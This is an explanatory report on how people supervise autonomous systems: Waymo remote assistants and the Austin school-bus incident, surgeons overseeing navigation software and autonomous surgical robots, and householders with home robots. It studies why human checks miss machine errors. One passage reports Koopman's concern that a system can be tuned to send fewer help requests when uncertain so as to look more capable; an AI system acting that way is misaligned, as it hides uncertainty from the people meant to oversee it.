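### Errors that never reach the assistant

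Remote assistance depends on the software detecting when it needs help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. If a car misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty, it sends no question, and nobody in the operations centre is watching for the mistake.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2026), argues that many robotaxi incidents happen for this reason. He cites cars from two companies that drove into freshly poured concrete. He also cites a Cruise robotaxi that hit a woman and then, without waiting for remote help, began another manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. She was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her along the road.

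Waymo's recalls in November 2026 may include other silent failures. One recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). If the software treated the closed lanes as open, it would not have prompted a question to a remote assistant. California had already barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several drove into active construction zones.

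Some dangers also develop too quickly for the car to ask a remote assistant for help. In January 2026 a child in Santa Monica ran out between queuing cars, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. In Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the remote assistant becomes involved only after the impact, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. Waymo says its cars' requests to remote assistants are not designed to help avoid collisions.

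A remote assistant can prevent an error only if the car asks for help and the assistant answers correctly. Suppose a car asks for help in 80% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong, and assistants answer correctly 98% of the time. They would prevent 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%, of the errors. Perfect answers would raise this only to 80%, so improving the car's ability to detect when it needs help would prevent far more errors than improving the assistants' answers.

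### The wrong answer in Austin

In the Austin school-bus case of 12 January 2026, the car did send a question to a remote assistant. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which may change, the morning was clear and dry, and at about 7:55 a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of a road with two through-lanes in each direction. The driverless Waymo, heading east in the lane nearest the middle, was the first vehicle to stop.

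Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed on the eastbound side. The assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed, becoming the sixth to pass the bus.

The account doesn't describe what was on the assistant's screen. The assistant may have lacked a clear view of the signals, because at least one lane of traffic separated the two vehicles. The bus's red lights were flashing, so a still image or uneven video could have shown them dark. If either happened, a more careful person might have given the same answer.

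The question's wording may also have made the answer ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would at least have revealed what the assistant thought they saw. The published wording also left out what the car would do next. An assistant who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus loading children might have looked again or asked for more time.

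Other drivers could also have misled the assistant. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and people often take moving traffic as a sign that it is safe to go. The NTSB has not established whether the assistant saw those vehicles or whether any of these factors affected the answer. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months.

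Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The assistant was working in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the assistant's answer.

### A separate fault in the software

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, at least partly because of a software fault that the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and moved off to make room.

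That was a reasoning error, since the cars had recognised the bus but made a bad decision about it. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In the Austin incident eight weeks later, the car had stopped and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it is looking into happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA also intends to find out what caused these later incidents. The cause could be the old fault, a new one, wrong advice from assistants or some combination, and a total count of illegal passes can't show which. Waymo says its cars have received no citations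 for passing school buses since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News quotes the company's statement that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen by Waymo cars at that point. These totals don't show which group does better without the number of buses each encountered, because the city has far more human drivers than robotaxis. In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus. But the Waymo had stopped correctly, and it would have stayed there if the assistant had said "Yes".

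### When a vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. His office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

The assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to cross, the car can detect the cyclist itself and wait. But when the car asks about something its own software can't determine, such as whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

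Koopman describes a similar case in San Francisco. A remote assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction, leading to an incident with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that the assistant was in effect driving, because the answer put the car in the junction. He is right that someone can cause a dangerous movement without touching a steering wheel, though who should bear responsibility is a separate question.

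An assistant's mistakes also matter more as the software improves. Suppose cars meet 1,000 doubtful situations and would get 50 wrong without help. If they ask about all of them, follow every answer, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time, errors fall to 20. But if better software would get only 10 wrong alone, asking a person every time would double the errors to 20. The company would then do better to send fewer questions, or to require stronger evidence before a stationary car moves.

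A second assistant could check any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus. If each assistant were wrong 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. But poor images that misled the first assistant would probably mislead the second too.

### What waiting makes possible

The best argument for remote assistance is that the assistant has time to think when the vehicle is stationary. A driver supervising a car at motorway speed may have three or four seconds to notice an error and act. A robotaxi that has stopped in a quiet street can wait half a minute for an answer, and the assistant knows where to look. The companies also say their vehicles can pull over or reach a safe position if the connection fails.

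Waiting is less safe in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. Waymo has a tool for moving a car onto the shoulder because a stopped car can itself be a hazard. Remote assistants also may not be able to work out quickly how to free a stopped car. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that several Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, and that resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote assistants helping.

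Koopman also doubts that someone can understand a chaotic scene quickly after switching from another task. He suggests it might take 45 seconds or a minute, and longer for a remote person who has poor video at night and can't feel the car move or tell where a sound is coming from. These are estimates, not measurements. They don't necessarily conflict with Waymo's statement that an answer takes seconds on average, because an average can include many simple questions, such as whether a passenger has left the car. The time needed for the hardest requests would be more informative than the average.

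He thinks a remote person can reliably help only after the car has made itself stable. That limits which errors assistants can prevent, but most of the companies describe much the same role for them.

### Forty-three cars for each assistant

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. At 400,000 rides a week, each assistant covered about 34 rides an hour, assuming demand was spread evenly through the week.

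Nobody could watch 43 cars continuously, and Waymo doesn't ask its assistants to. Their workload depends on how often the cars send questions and how long people take to answer them, neither of which Waymo has published in detail. If every car sent one question an hour and each took 30 seconds to answer, they would create 25 hours of work every hour, and the 70 assistants would be busy about 36% of the time. On those assumptions, a car would rarely have to wait for an assistant.

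Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With 70 assistants, that would be about 64 vehicles each. Waymo would need about 105 assistants to keep the February ratio. But Waymo says its cars now send fewer requests per mile, so a higher ratio wouldn't necessarily mean more work for each assistant.

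These averages assume that requests arrive independently of one another, but they did not when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. The robotaxis normally requested guidance at traffic lights that weren't working. With a whole section of the city dark, they overwhelmed the assistants with requests, according to a Waymo lawyer whose remarks Axios reported. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, which would have made it harder for the cars to send questions or receive answers.

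Such a queue could build up quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for two minutes between dark junctions and need a 30-second answer at every one. Seventy assistants can give 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every seven minutes and spends five of those minutes standing at a junction. With 100 cars, hardly any would wait longer than the 30 seconds it takes to get an answer. The example understates the wait, because it assumes that every assistant in the world is free to help one city.

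Employing enough assistants for a citywide power cut would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. Zoox says it can bring in more staff, move requests between centres or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo's lawyer said the company had learned that its cars sometimes need to proceed without an answer, treating a junction whose traffic lights are out as a four-way stop. This should keep traffic moving, but it also removes the human check, so if a car misjudges one of those junctions, no assistant will have had the chance to notice and prevent the error.

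Koopman worries that companies will also cut requests for the wrong reasons. Each request costs money and may delay a passenger, and a low request rate makes the software look more capable. Engineers rewarded for reducing requests could improve the software, or they could simply make it send fewer requests when it is uncertain.

### How often assistants are right

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility says such numbers would be misleading because companies count them differently. Waymo considers them trade secrets and says the raw number of requests isn't material to how well its system performs. Aurora says only that the frequency varies.

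These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by request rate. A cautious car that often asks for help may be safer than one that rarely does. But frequent requests make the accuracy of the answers more important, and the letters don't give an error rate for assistants either. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe such events publicly.

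The companies can measure accuracy. Waymo logs every exchange, checks a sample and assesses assistants on correctness and handling time. However, an assistant who feels pressed to answer quickly may not take a second look at an unclear image. Waymo also suspends an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This should discourage carelessness, but it won't help assistants see what is in a blurred image.

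In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit is evidence that the procedures are sound, but it doesn't show how often assistants give the right answer.

Remote assistants at Aurora work 12-hour day or night shifts, while those at May Mobility work shifts of under eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Answering questions is more active than watching an empty road, so the laboratory finding that people miss more the longer they watch may not apply directly. Night work and fatigue could still affect accuracy.

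The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. California has a training rule for remote staff, which Zoox says it meets. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that operate vehicles without a responsible person on board, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

A regulator could ask each company to have independent reviewers answer a random sample of past questions again, using both the original images and whatever the car recorded afterwards. It would be most useful to report two error rates, one for answers that kept a car waiting unnecessarily and another for answers that sent it forward when it should have waited. A single combined rate could hide a few mistakes like the one in Austin among thousands of harmless delays.

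## Surgeons and clinicians supervising medical robots

The errors a surgeon has to catch, and the time available to catch them, depend largely on who moves the instruments. A surgeon checking a plan before the first cut may have much longer than the half minute a stopped robotaxi can wait for an answer, but may have less than a second once a blade is moving near an artery.

### Who moves the instruments

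In most robotic surgery, the surgeon controls all of the robot's movements. The widely used da Vinci robot copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console and performs no task automatically. Some surgeons move the instruments themselves but rely on AI guidance, meaning software that shows where an instrument is or labels the tissue on a screen. In a few kinds of operation, a robot performs a step by itself while the surgeon supervises.

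*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out pre-programmed actions for a particular task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
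| 3 | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery |
| 4 and 5 | Works with high or full autonomy | 0 | – |

These counts cover robot models, not operations, so they don't show how many patients each kind treats. They also don't show how common AI guidance is, because many guidance tools aren't robots. Two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and the makers of three others advertised such features. Only 19 came with clinical test data.

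The levels for surgical robots don't match those for cars. A Level 3 car lets its driver look away from the road, but a surgeon using TSolution One has to watch the cutting tool. *Surgery 4.0* uses a different scale, which places the same kind of bone milling at Level 4, along with eye lasers that run a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set them up.

A surgeon who controls the robot's every movement has few machine decisions to check, but working at a console makes it harder to see the rest of the room. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, the surgeon can't clearly see the operating table, patient, robot or team, and robotic arms commonly collide as a result. Bedside staff can watch for such problems, but they may pay less attention if they have less to do because the surgeon controls extra instruments.

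### The TruDi reports

Surgeons using AI guidance still control the instruments themselves, but the software may give them false information. Much of *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, concerns the TruDi Navigation System. The system, which is not a robot, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations.

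Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

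| Type of evidence | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | At least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of spinal fluid, a punctured skull base and two strokes. Most reports allege that TruDi gave the wrong instrument position. | Unconfirmed |
| Lawsuits | Two patients who had strokes allege that the AI contributed. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. | Denied by Acclarent and still in court in February 2026 |
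| Established causes | None | – |

The jump from eight reports to at least 100 could have causes other than AI. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations in each period, so some of the increase may come from wider use. The FDA also cautions that several reports can describe the same incident, that reports often lack detail, and that they can't by themselves show who or what was to blame.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries. Acclarent says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the allegations in the lawsuits. Both lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, so they provide little evidence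 about how other surgeons fare with TruDi.

According to at least 16 reports, AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to confused users or problems with how the data appeared on screen. But Medtronic was judging its own product, and a confusing screen can itself lead a clinician to miss an error.

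### When the screen is the only evidence

A navigation system starts with a scan taken before the operation. The computer matches the scan to the patient's head, a process called registration, then tracks the instrument and draws its tip on the scan. The surgeon also has an endoscope, a thin camera that shows the tissue in front of it but not an artery behind bone.

If the registration is off by three millimetres, the display can still look normal. The instrument tip moves smoothly with the surgeon's hand, and the anatomy around it is the patient's own. A surgeon could therefore watch the screen with full attention and still miss the error.

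Target registration error is the distance between a point's displayed position and its true position. *The Role of Augmented Reality Neuronavigation in Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a review of surgery through the nose to the base of the skull, gives 2 mm or less as the generally accepted goal but reports that conventional systems did not consistently achieve acceptable accuracy. With an error of 2 mm, an instrument that appears to be 3 mm from an artery could be anywhere from 1 to 5 mm away.

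One of the TruDi lawsuits describes a situation like this. A lawyer for the patient told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A court order prevented Reuters from reviewing those records. Even if the lawyer's description is accurate, it doesn't establish that TruDi displayed the wrong position.

Surgeons can check a display against something they can see directly. *In vivo estimation of target registration errors during augmented reality laparoscopic surgery* (Thompson, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for liver operations that projects a model of the liver onto the live video. The surgeon compares landmarks visible in both and estimates how far apart they are. A sinus surgeon can touch a known piece of bone with an instrument and check where the screen shows the instrument's tip. Such checks are most reliable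 near the landmark, but the structure the surgeon is worried about may be deeper.

Micro-Doppler, a small ultrasound probe that detects blood flow, gives more independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the earlier scan. AI may also help by recognising anatomy in the endoscope's picture. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, AI improved people's recognition of the sella, the safe place to enter, across levels of expertise. It reduced false positives most. These are the more dangerous errors because a surgeon who mistakes the carotid artery for the sella may cut into it.

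### A robot that corrects itself

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) presents a system that carries out part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon moving the instruments. The system controls a da Vinci robot, using it to clip and cut so that the gallbladder is separated from its duct and artery. It learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on tissue from 34 pigs, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*.

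SRT-H has a high-level model and a low-level model. Every three seconds, the high-level model uses the latest five endoscope images to produce the next surgical step (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a flag showing whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction (such as moving the right arm to the right). The low-level model receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the surgical step if it is off. It combines what it receives with camera images to generate about two seconds of movement.

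For part of the training data, people deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. A video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before a language instruction redirects it to one. The words seem to change the movement here, unlike in the robot arm that worked equally well when its reasoning traces were gibberish.

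Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders, all removed from the animals' bodies and none used in its training. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that SRT-H completed all 17 steps on every gallbladder and corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. People loaded new clips and changed tools, but nobody intervened in the surgery. SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

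Eight successes are too few to show that the system is reliable. Even if SRT-H failed in 31% of operations, it would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers used red dye to imitate blood in another demonstration.

The high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 5% error rate would produce about one wrong flag a minute. Every operation succeeded, so most such errors must have been harmless or recoverable.

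A supervisor could correct SRT-H by speaking to it. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, told Science Friday that the surgeon would be the supervisor. But in the eight operations, the software caught the errors. The experiment did not measure how many errors a surgeon would notice, how quickly they would respond or how often they would interrupt a correct movement.

Spoken corrections would work better for some errors than others. "Move the left gripper closer to me" takes nearly three seconds to say at an ordinary pace. That is fast enough when the gripper is hovering over the tissue, but too slow once the scissors are closing on the wrong tube. A surgeon reading the instructions could also catch a plan to clip the wrong tube before the arm moved. Reading them might not have helped when the arm went for both tubes, because its instruction may have been correct.

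Later tests suggest that SRT-H could cut the wrong tube. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) evaluated a single-camera version of SRT-H in a simulator, an AI model that generates video of the expected result of each movement. In some of the simulated operations, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. The simulator can also make errors, so these results don't show how often a real robot would fail.

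### Live animals

Another research team has since used a robot to operate on live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot that removed the appendix from three of four rabbits, cutting with an electrically heated instrument. The learned policy, the network that chose the movements, controlled the robot for 14.7 to 34.2 seconds per rabbit, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments.

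In the fourth rabbit, software that enforces the robot's joint limits stopped the arm as control passed to the policy, before any of the policy's commands had reached tissue. The researchers also monitored how far each instrument strayed from the fixed point where it entered the body. The system would stop at 5 mm, and under the policy no instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm. The only readings above 5 mm came while a person was controlling the robot.

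A simple software limit therefore did what people might expect the supervising surgeon to do. This worked because a joint position is easy to measure. A limit on movement can't detect that the robot is about to cut the wrong structure if its movements are perfectly controlled, so the surgeon would still have to catch that error.

### Asking for help and watching for errors

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes two ways of handing control to a supervising surgeon. In the first, the surgeon decides when to intervene, which requires watching continuously and predicting what the robot will do next. In the second, the robot requests the handover. The paper tests the second on a real surgical robot handling soft tissue, using the system's uncertainty to decide when to hand over.

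The suturing robot in *STITCH* (2024) tried to close a wound in artificial tissue with six stitches in a row. In one version of the test, it could request help up to twice from a supervising surgeon, who made a single recovery movement and immediately returned control to the robot. The surgeon only had to fix problems the robot had already reported, so the experiment doesn't show whether surgeons notice failures the robot doesn't report, such as a needle entering the wrong layer of tissue.

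Several searches found no study in which researchers inserted errors while surgeons supervised autonomous suturing or cutting. One may exist, but for now we have no detection rate or reaction time for this job. The closest measurements come from clinicians checking treatment plans and medical images, a task that doesn't involve supervising a robot or stopping it while it moves.

### Checking a radiotherapy plan

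A radiotherapy plan sets out where a machine will aim its beams and how much radiation it will deliver. Medical physicists review the plan before treatment, so they can stop, measure and go back to an earlier page.

Physicists who review radiation treatment plans miss about a third of the errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two studies of these reviews. Physicists detected 67% of 113 errors in the study by Gopan and colleagues, and 63% in the one by Ford and colleagues. When Ford's group combined the physicists' review with other safeguards, including reviews by doctors and therapists and measurements of the radiation beam, the combination caught 97% of errors before they affected the patient. The other checks must therefore have caught about 92% of what the physicists missed. Some of these checks use evidence that a second physicist reading the same plan would not have.

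A checklist helped reviewers find more errors in automatically generated plans. The people testing it found the first version far too long, but a much shorter one improved detection about as much.

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes tests with inserted errors, the kind of experiment that surgical robots need. Five radiation therapists checked scans before an automated planner used them. Four caught every error and responded correctly. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans anyway and scored 33%. A study that recorded only what people noticed would have missed this failure to correct the errors.

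Physicists also reviewed the outlines that the software had drawn around organs and tumours. None of them noticed one of the errors, which was that some slices of the scan were missing. To catch it, they had to notice that something was absent, as with a cyclist missing from a car's display.

### Does expertise protect?

Hospitals might hope that an experienced surgeon would catch errors that a trainee would miss. The clearest test of this idea comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

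| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a commercial product's should be, so people using a more reliable system might be worse at catching its errors.

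A smaller study found that the AI's false marks swayed less experienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in scans where the AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature. Of the scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when they worked without AI and 23.3% when they worked with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones.

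Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. The two experiments also tested different errors. A reader can check a false mark by inspecting that spot, but a radiologist has to judge the whole mammogram again to catch a wrong overall rating. Perhaps experts resist AI errors best when they can check a specific claim quickly, although two experiments with different tasks can't establish this.

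Clinicians can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision about treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026) tested trainee doctors on breast images, some with wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees recorded a correct classification despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

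Senior clinicians can also be too accepting of AI output when they have time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing expert reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. They had mainly erred by accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. They corrected these ratings only after seeing an independent answer, so more time with the same text might not have helped much.

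Years on the job don't clearly predict performance in radiotherapy either. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (July 2026) used software to recheck charts that four physicists had already checked. The software found remaining errors in about 27% of the charts checked by a physicist with roughly ten years' experience, and in about 35 to 47% of those checked by colleagues with less than three years or more than twenty. The differences were not statistically significant, and with only four physicists they could easily reflect individual habits or different charts.

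Help aimed at beginners may also hinder experts. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (August 2026), surgeons watched videos of operations, with or without an AI overlay, and reported any patient injuries they saw. Surgeons without an advanced skills certificate recognised more injuries with the overlay. Certified surgeons recognised 70.4% of injuries with it and 84.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study tested whether an overlay helps people notice surgical injuries, not machine errors.

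Overall, experience seems to reduce the effect of bad advice without removing it. The surgical society SAGES reasonably warns in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation. Experience also can't help much with a faulty instrument position if the screen is the only source of information about it.

### The same check during movement

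None of these clinicians had to stop a moving instrument. How long a supervising surgeon has to stop one depends on its speed and its distance from the structure at risk. The table assumes a 5 mm gap and a tool that stops instantly. The last column uses a response time of 1.1 seconds, about how long people watching Mishler and Chen's video took to press a key when an oncoming car crossed the centre line.

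| Tool speed | Time to cross 5 mm | Distance covered in 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 2.5 s | 2.2 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 1.0 s | 5.5 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 0.5 s | 11 mm |

The surgeon would stop the tool in time only at the slowest speed. This assumes the surgeon recognises the mistake as soon as the tool starts towards the structure, but at that point the movement may look much like a correct approach to the tissue beside it. In the rabbit operations, the cutting current was on for a total of 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal, so a surgeon who hesitated for a couple of seconds could have missed much of the cut.

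Designers can avoid this problem by having the surgeon decide before the robot moves. Lee and colleagues note that the Level 2 and Level 3 robots now on the market require the surgeon to review and choose the automated actions. A surgeon approving a bone-milling plan has time to compare it with the scan, much as a physicist does with a radiotherapy plan. The plan can still be wrong, or the bone can shift after approval, so a person or a machine has to monitor the cutting.

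Advance approval is harder for soft tissue, which moves during surgery and can make a plan out of date within seconds. The robot could instead pause immediately before each irreversible action, with the scissors open around the tube it intends to cut. SRT-H already pauses for people to load clips and change tools, so one more pause would add little time. The surgeon would see the actual target and could check it from another angle. But after approving hundreds of correct cuts, the surgeon might start approving them out of habit, as people do with other reliable machines. Occasional test errors on a simulator would then be needed to show whether the surgeon was still checking.

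## Householders and remote helpers supervising home robots

A hospital can train its surgeons, keep them beside the robot and test whether they are still checking its work, but a household can do very little of this. The person responsible for a home robot may have had no training, and may be cooking, asleep or at work while it runs. The only person in the room could be a small child or someone too frail to reach the off switch.

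*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a faulty robot that repeats the same medication reminder to an elderly person with dementia, who then takes an overdose. That person is best placed to catch the error, but dementia makes them the least able to do so. The paper also notes that ISO 13482, the safety standard for such robots, covered hazards such as noise and motion but not the danger of people relying on a robot too much or too little.

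### A hot pan on the table

Suppose a householder asks a robot to clear the table after dinner. The robot should put the plates and bowls into a plastic washing-up tub, but leave a pan that has just come off the stove where it is until it cools. It could put the hot pan in the tub because it mistakes the pan for a cool bowl, or because it recognizes that the pan is hot and decides to put it there anyway.

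| Moment | Perception error: "cool bowl" | Reasoning error: "hot pan, into the tub" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot looks over the table | Visible only if an app shows the label | Not visible, because the label is right |
| It announces its plan, if it does so | The word "bowl" gives the error away | The word "tub" gives the error away |
| It reaches for the pan | Unclear, since it might be moving the pan somewhere safe | Unclear, for the same reason |
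| It carries the pan to the tub | Visible | Visible |

Without an app or an announcement, someone on the sofa cannot tell the two errors apart, and neither is clear until the pan is moving towards the tub. If the tub is a metre away and the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the pan reaches it in four seconds. Someone already watching could stop the arm in that time, but a person who looks up halfway has only two seconds, and a person in the next room could not stop it.

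Stopping the robot can also leave a hazard behind. If the robot is holding a hot pan, a person still has to get the pan out of its gripper and down safely.

Householders miss a home robot's errors mainly because they are not in the room. If a householder is in the room for a fifth of the robot's working time and catches two-thirds of the errors that happen in front of them, they will catch about 13% of all its errors.

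A robot that asks for help needs less supervision. *InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) describes a planner for home robots that checks whether the camera has found the requested object and whether the arm can reach it. If either check fails, the robot gives the reason and asks the user for guidance. It can also ask when it finds two matching objects, or when a request is as vague as "something to drink".

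In planning tests that included such failures, with unfamiliar objects and wording, the planner succeeded 95% of the time. The same language model succeeded 36% of the time when the researchers relied on prompts instead of extra training. The tests used a prepared set of replies, so they don't show how well householders would answer. A robot that mistook the hot pan for a bowl would pass both checks, because it would have found a "bowl" within reach, and so would have no reason to ask.

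### Obeying a robot that is visibly faulty

A householder who does notice something odd may still go along with it. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. Forty people, aged 19 to 60, came one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so the friend's robot greeted them.

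The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for the others it carried out their choices incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. It then asked everyone to do four unusual things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with the password it gave them.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. But 89.4% of 40 people isn't a whole number, and the university probably meant the share of requests followed, since the figure matches 143 of the 160 requests the robot made.

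Afterwards, Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) gave answers the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they had just followed instructions. One wrote that they found a request odd but did not question it. These people had noticed the problem and could easily have refused. Six people (15%) expressed regret.

Eight people (20%) mentioned being in an experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave that way. The true number may be higher, because the questionnaire didn't ask about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, and some brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel safe in any study a university has approved, whatever a machine asks them to do.

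People also had a reason to comply, because the letters and the plant belonged to the robot's owner and the robot's requests might have reflected what the owner wanted. Householders know which letters are theirs and would probably object sooner, but a babysitter or visiting carer would be in much the same position as Salem's participants.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) note in *Piggybacking Robots* that people were less willing to do things that couldn't be undone. Householders may therefore be more careful about the errors that matter most, provided they realise an action is irreversible.

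### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot when their safety seemed to depend on it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) says the robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

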